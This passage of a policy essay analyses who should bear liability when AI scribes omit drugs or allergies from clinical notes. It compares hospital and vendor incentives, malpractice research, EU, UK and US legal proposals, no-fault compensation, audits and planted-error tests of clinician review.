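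Hospitals can reduce errors more cheaply than that. Suppose physicians at a hospital sign a million AI-drafted notes a year and catch none of the serious errors. With the starting values, there would be 20,000 serious errors, 40 injuries and $20 million in losses, of which the hospital would pay $600,000. If better settings and regular audits halved the errors, total losses would fall by $10 million a year, but the hospital would save only $300,000 of that. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $300,000 on such a program, but not the $2 million it might take to do it well.

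The possible revenue from extra visits also discourages review. In the five-hospital study, clinicians who used AI scribes had half a visit more per week, which brought in $167 a month per clinician. But this is weak evidence that hospitals are filling the saved time with patients. Half a visit takes perhaps 10 minutes, and scribe users saved 16 minutes a day, or 80 minutes in a five-day week. Most of that time went elsewhere, and a hospital could ask clinicians to spend some of it on review.

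John Lee, an emergency physician and consultant, is more pessimistic. *AI in Clinical Practice*, Lee's slides for an April 2026 National Academies workshop, contrasts official safeguards with what happens in practice. Lee described the "human in the loop" as a physician reviewing for five seconds while managing five other things, and monitoring as "dashboards no one has staff to act on". Lee gave no data on how common this is, but the model predicts it for a hospital that responds only to its expected legal costs.

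### What the vendor gains

A vendor can lower p for all its customers at once. If it drafts 50 million notes a year and nobody catches the errors, halving the number of errors would prevent 1,000 injuries and $500 million in losses. Patients would claim for 3% of those losses, or $15 million. A vendor that bore 30% of the fault would save $4.5 million a year, so a fix that cost $3 million would pay for itself.

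The contract can reverse that result. In the earlier example of a $2,000,000 verdict, a liability cap reduced the vendor's final share from 30% to 3%. If that happened in every case, the fix would save the vendor only $450,000, so the vendor would lose money by making notes safer, even though patients would benefit just as much.

Competition could give vendors a better reason to improve if hospitals could tell which AI scribe was safest. But some contracts prohibit customers from publishing test results, and error rates are easy to manipulate. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check suspected errors, and changing only the instructions raised the share the models confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Without making up any figures, a vendor could advertise a low error rate by choosing instructions that lead the models to confirm fewer errors.

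### Does malpractice liability improve care?

Researchers have tested whether malpractice liability deters poor care by comparing places, periods and physicians with different levels of malpractice risk. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, JAMA, 2020) reviewed 37 such studies, most of which found no link between greater liability risk and better care. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. In obstetrics, nine studies found no association and seven found limited evidence of one.

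This is roughly what the model predicts. Many of the studies looked at legal changes that affect how much an injured patient can collect. If a physician expects to pay almost none of the award, a change in its size shouldn't affect behavior much.

But a failure to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, because deaths and readmissions have many causes and a modest improvement in care could be hard to detect. The JAMA editorial also argued that grouping subtle legal reforms with other measures, such as insurance premiums and claims, may have biased the review toward finding no effect.

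However, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, according to the abstract of an earlier version posted by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The caps limited payments without changing what counts as negligence, so the finding suggests that the amount at stake can matter, at least to hospitals.

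Courtemanche and Garuccio include that study in their broader review but conclude that caps generally have not made patients' outcomes worse. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, supported their research. The conclusion is still reasonable, because most of the studies they cite on quality of care found no clear effect.

Active-duty patients treated on US military bases cannot sue their physicians for malpractice. Researchers used this as a natural experiment and found that physicians ordered fewer diagnostic tests for these patients, with no evidence that birth outcomes were worse. The threat of lawsuits evidently led physicians to order more tests without measurably improving care. Similarly, a physician who fears a lawsuit over an AI-drafted note might add defensive phrases to it without checking the medication list.

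The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the award. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that care may improve when states hold physicians to a higher clinical standard, but found no decline in quality after states capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement came in areas where care had been worse. For AI scribes, this suggests that requiring physicians to check for new drugs and allergies could do more than raising damages for breaching a vague duty to review.

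These studies are good evidence against assuming that liability will make physicians verify their drafts, but they can't rule out that it will, because none of them measured how carefully clinicians check notes.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to prevent accidents, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and prevention.

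In the warfarin case, this looks like an argument for holding the physician liable, because nobody else could have corrected that draft so cheaply.

The answer changes if one considers all drafts instead of only this one. The physician didn't know which note would lack a drug, so the relevant cost is for checking every note. At $6 a check, preventing one injury costs $250,000. The vendor's $3 million fix would prevent 1,000 injuries, which is $3,000 per injury prevented. Even if clinicians already caught 60% of the errors, the fix would cost only $7,500 per injury prevented.

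Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking who is best placed to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and act on the comparison. Their version also favors making vendors pay for errors that follow a pattern, because a vendor has data on millions of drafts, while a physician sees only a few thousand a year.

The clinician is sometimes better placed than the vendor to prevent an error, because only the clinician can add facts that the microphone never picked up. Holding clinicians liable makes most sense for these omissions, though insurance still weakens the effect on their behavior.

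### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares these people to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault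 and the control room lacked the information the operators needed.

An omission in a draft resembles those closed valves because nothing on the screen reveals it. But the physician in the warfarin case had heard the patient name the drug, and the operators had no such information. The comparison fits the colleague better, because the colleague also relied on a source that looked complete and was wrong, although the colleague could have asked the patient.

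Crootof, Kaminski and Price explain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that if the law blames whoever makes the final decision, a company has a reason to keep a human involved even if that human cannot affect the result. This incentive, they write, "carries no requirement that the human be effective". Scribe vendors have other reasons to want clinicians to review notes, including accuracy, but a nominal sign-off protects the vendors legally almost as well as a careful one.

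Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly bear responsibility for a decision if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. The physician in the warfarin case had the power to edit the note, had heard about the drug and could judge that it mattered. Whether the physician had enough time depends on the schedule. If the hospital allowed two minutes for each note and the physician signed within seconds, it is fair to blame the physician. If the next patient was always waiting, much of the blame belongs to the hospital.

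*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people who use AI to those who create it. That would be too broad if it covered every error in a note. A physician who heard about a patient's warfarin would have even less reason to write it down, and the vendor would be liable for omitting facts its software never received.

The arguments about cost and blame support the same result more often than they seem to. If the transcript contains "warfarin" but the draft omits it, the vendor could have caught the omission at little expense, and nothing on the screen alerted the physician. Making the vendor bear a substantial share of the resulting loss would be efficient and fair. If the patient showed the physician a pill bottle without naming the drug aloud, only the physician could have added it to the note, and the vendor should owe nothing.

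## Laws and proposals that would divide responsibility differently

In the earlier $2,000,000 example, the jury put 30% of the fault on the vendor, but a contract cap left the hospital paying $1,940,000. Some laws and proposals would prevent that result, and others would make it more common. The table shows who would pay the woman on warfarin under each one, and who would have a financial reason to prevent another omission.

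| Law or proposal | Who pays the patient | Who gains a reason to prevent omissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The vendor can owe the full amount if its software is defective | The vendor, unless its contract passes the cost to the hospital |
| RISE Act (US bill) | The hospital, or nobody for the vendor's share | The hospital |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | The hospital and the vendor | Both |
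| Institution-wide liability | The hospital, even for physicians it doesn't employ | The hospital |
| No-fault compensation | A public fund | Nobody, unless the fund charges more for unsafe products |
| Safe harbor for careful reviewers | The physician still pays in this case, having signed within seconds | Clinicians and hospitals |

### The European Union's directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly defines software as a product, a question US courts have not settled. Under the directive, a vendor is liable, without proof of carelessness, if its product lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" and injures someone. A hospital that develops an AI scribe for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

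The new rules cover products that companies first sell or put into use in the EU after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still governs older products. Many scribes were on the market before that date, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a scribe that has since switched to a new language model counts as a new product.

In the warfarin case, the vendor would say that people are entitled to expect only a draft that a physician will correct. The patient would reply that the court must consider "reasonably foreseeable use", which arguably includes physicians signing in a hurry. If she won that argument, the physician's carelessness would not reduce what the vendor owed her, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the harm. In a US state with several liability, the vendor would owe only its 30% share.

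The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

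Deleted records weaken the duty to disclose evidence. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that routinely erased the transcript after a week could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption about technical complexity.

The best argument for the directive is that it makes the vendor liable to the patient for errors that only the vendor can reduce across millions of drafts. But it protects only the injured person, not the hospital, from contract terms that limit liability. A vendor could still try to recover the money from the hospital through an indemnity like the one in Heidi's terms. If it succeeded, it would have much less reason to improve its software.

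Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can.

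National versions will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to use the presumption about technical complexity. Finland also won't let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defense would be weak for omissions anyway, because researchers have reported them for years.

None of this helps a patient prove that a physician or hospital was careless. In 2022, the European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but it withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules and center-right members answered that the EU's AI Act was enough.

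### Britain's guidance

Britain has left the EU, so the new directive doesn't apply there. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the old directive, and it is unclear whether the act covers software supplied online. British policy on AI scribes therefore depends mostly on guidance to the health service.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells institutions to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. It also tells them to audit their notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A national registry lists suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete.

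NHS England warns that NHS organizations "may still be liable" for claims involving AI, particularly where they owe the patient a duty they cannot delegate. It advises them to set out suppliers' responsibilities in contracts. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, written for suppliers, gives similar advice and calls liability for such claims "largely uncharted".

If the woman on warfarin were a patient of an English general practice, a state-backed scheme would probably pay her. The scheme has covered negligence in NHS general practice since April 2019, and GPs pay no subscription for it. She would be better protected than a patient whose doctor had too little insurance, but the award would give the practice almost no financial reason to check its notes. The vendor would have a reason to improve its software only if the NHS recovered money from it.

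The medical device rules put little pressure on vendors either. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, published guidance titled *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe that only transcribes or summarizes a visit for a clinician to review is not a device. The same software becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A scribe that files notes without review and orders tests by itself is also a device.

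According to Stanciuc, the NHS was using 27 scribes in August 2026, none of them regulated as a medical device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a November 2025 search that found 118 scribes marketed to UK clinicians. Vendors claimed that nine of these were medical devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class.

In an MHRA example relevant to the warfarin case, software that fills in a medication list and prompts the clinician about potentially missing data is not a device, as long as the clinician confirms the result and the software recommends nothing new. A vendor in Britain could therefore add a check for missing drugs without bringing its software under device regulation. In the same guidance, the MHRA advises manufacturers to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings, which it ranks as the weakest protection.

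These rules may change. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) sets out a national commission's proposals for a new framework, published in September 2026. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's health safety investigator has also opened an investigation into AI scribes. The investigator examines causes and does not assign blame or liability.

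### Two opposed bills in the US Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a physician, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model, give professionals documentation of the model's known limitations and failures, and keep that documentation up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

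A scribe vendor that had documented its omissions could probably use this protection against a claim by the woman on warfarin. Under joint and several liability, the hospital would then pay the full $2,000,000 and could recover nothing from the vendor. Under several liability, the patient would lose $600,000 if state law let the jury assign fault to the immune vendor.

The bill would reward a vendor for disclosing a defect even if the vendor could have fixed it. For example, a vendor could write "may omit newly mentioned medications" in its documentation and leave the problem alone. The bill's supporters can fairly argue that disclosure is still valuable, because hospitals could compare products and a physician who knew that an AI scribe often left out new drugs could check for them.

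The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Injured people could bring claims against developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability. As introduced, the bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

The patient would no longer have to persuade a judge that software is a product, but she would still have to prove a defect, and the vendor could still blame the physician. The restriction on contracts might matter more to the hospital. If it made the $60,000 cap unenforceable, the hospital could recover the vendor's full $600,000 share, and the vendor would have a much stronger reason to prevent omissions. Opponents can object that small companies could not afford the lawsuits and that a federal claim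 would partly duplicate state law.

Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that other people were at fault. In the warfarin case, the vendor could therefore blame the physician, but neither of them could blame the software alone.

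Federal law might override some of these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and asking advisers to draft legislation that would override some of them. An executive order can't repeal a state's injury law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed such legislation.

### The American Medical Association's position

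The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to limit physicians' liability for AI. Under a policy it adopted in 2019, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. If an institution requires physicians to use AI in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, the institution should be liable. The AMA also wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. It opposes contract terms that prevent users from disclosing flaws, and wants any party that enforces such a term to be liable for the resulting harm.

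This approach gives each party a reason to prevent the errors it can control, but it doesn't settle which party could control the error in the warfarin case, since the vendor knew most about the software and the physician knew about the drug. An AI scribe isn't autonomous, so the AMA's clearest rule for developers doesn't cover it. The rule about mandates would help a physician whose hospital required the scribe and left no time to review its drafts, but not one who had time to review them and didn't.

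The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in limiting their liability. Its proposal on secrecy would still help patients, because some scribe contracts prohibit hospitals from sharing test results.

### Making the institution liable for everyone

In 1994 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed that hospitals replace physicians as the defendants in malpractice cases over hospital care, even when the hospital doesn't employ the physician. A similar rule already applies at federal veterans' hospitals, where patients sue the United States instead of the employee.

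Such a rule would change little in the warfarin case, because the hospital employs the physician and already pays $1,400,000 before any contribution claim. But if the physician were a contractor, the hospital could have to pay $1,400,000 instead of $400,000.

Supporters of holding only the hospital liable can point out that it chooses the scribe, sets the schedule and can audit thousands of notes, none of which a physician can do alone. The patient would also not have to argue over which of the hospital's physicians was careless. When the Clinton administration considered the idea in 1993, many physicians opposed it, partly because they feared that hospitals would control how they practiced. That fear is reasonable, but telling physicians to check for new blood thinners would hardly interfere with their judgment.

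A more serious objection is that few injured patients bring claims, which is why the hospital in the earlier model gained so little from preventing errors. Making the hospital liable for more physicians would not lead more patients to sue.

### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme could reach those patients. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that AI strengthens the case for one, because patients may struggle to work out whom to sue and why the system failed. They wrote about AI that advises clinicians, but the woman on warfarin has a similar problem because two physicians, a hospital and a vendor could all blame each other.

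Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated injured people through a public scheme instead of letting them sue for damages. A public body gathers the evidence and pays for unexpected injuries from treatment, using general taxes and a levy on workers. Patients had to show a medical error from 1992 to 2005, but they no longer do. Holm and colleagues explain that the injury must not be a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment.

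The woman would not need the recording to prove who had been careless. She might still have to argue that her injury qualified, because bleeding is a known risk of warfarin even when nobody makes a mistake. A claims handler would have to decide whether the antibiotic had caused an unusual injury, and her pharmacy records and blood tests could help show that it had.

Holm and colleagues accept that no-fault proposals most often fail because of their cost, since more patients qualify for payment. They also note the concern that such schemes weaken deterrence. Malpractice liability seems to do little to improve physicians' care, so the greater harm would probably come from reducing the vendor's incentive to fix its software.

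A fund could restore some of that incentive by charging each vendor a levy based on how often its drafts omit drugs or allergies, but someone would have to measure the omissions reliably.

### Audits and planted errors

Regulators, accreditors or large buyers could require those measurements without changing who pays for injuries. An audit would compare a random sample of drafts with recordings, focusing on medicines and allergies because mistakes about them can quickly injure a patient. A design rule could require the scribe to list every drug named in the transcript but missing from the draft, and to prompt the clinician about each one before they sign.

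If one product dominates the market, such a rule could affect most clinicians who use a scribe by changing that product alone. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 86% of the UK GPs who used a scribe used Heidi Health's.

Audits of drafts don't measure whether clinicians catch the errors. A planted-error test would:

1. The software removes a drug or an allergy from a small random share of drafts.
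2. The clinician reviews the draft as usual and signs it.
3. Before the note enters the record, the software restores the missing item and tells the clinician whether they had noticed.

Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If one draft in 50 contained a planted omission, a physician who signs 4,400 notes a year would see 88 such drafts. If the physician caught 60% of the omissions, the hospital would know the physician's true detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight of medical AI requires more than the formal presence of a human, and this test could show whether a hospital had more than this formal presence.

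The test deliberately puts false drafts in front of busy clinicians, so if the third step failed, the test could cause an injury like the one in the warfarin case. A hospital could start with simulated visits, as the experiment with drafted messages did, although clinicians who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. The hospital could move to real notes after showing that the software always restored the missing item.

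Hospitals also have a legal reason to avoid testing. If a hospital found that its physicians failed to notice half of the drugs omitted from AI drafts, a patient who later sued could use that result as strong evidence, unless state law protected it from discovery.

### A safe harbor for review that works

A safe harbor would give clinicians and hospitals a reason to accept these tests. A legislature could protect a clinician from malpractice liability for a missed error if the clinician had followed a review procedure that passed a planted-error test. The procedure could be the 15-second check for new drugs and allergies described earlier. In the 1990s Maine let physicians in some specialties cite compliance with written guidelines as a defense, but they rarely used that defense.

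The physician in the warfarin case signed within seconds and would get no protection, but a physician who followed the procedure and still missed the warfarin would be protected. The protection would make careful review more attractive to clinicians, particularly those who proofread everything because they fear lawsuits.

The main danger is that clinicians would click through the procedure without properly checking the notes. Legislators could reduce this danger by ending the protection if a hospital's clinicians caught less than a set share of errors. They would have to set that share with little evidence of how many errors clinicians can catch.

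Patients could also lose money under a law that declared the physician's conduct reasonable, because it would cancel the hospital's vicarious liability for that conduct. Under several liability, a patient with the same $2,000,000 in losses could be left without the physician's $1,000,000 share. A better law would protect the clinician personally but leave the hospital liable, as if missing the error were negligent. The patient would still receive her money, and the hospital would still have a reason to improve a procedure that missed drugs in the hospital's own tests.
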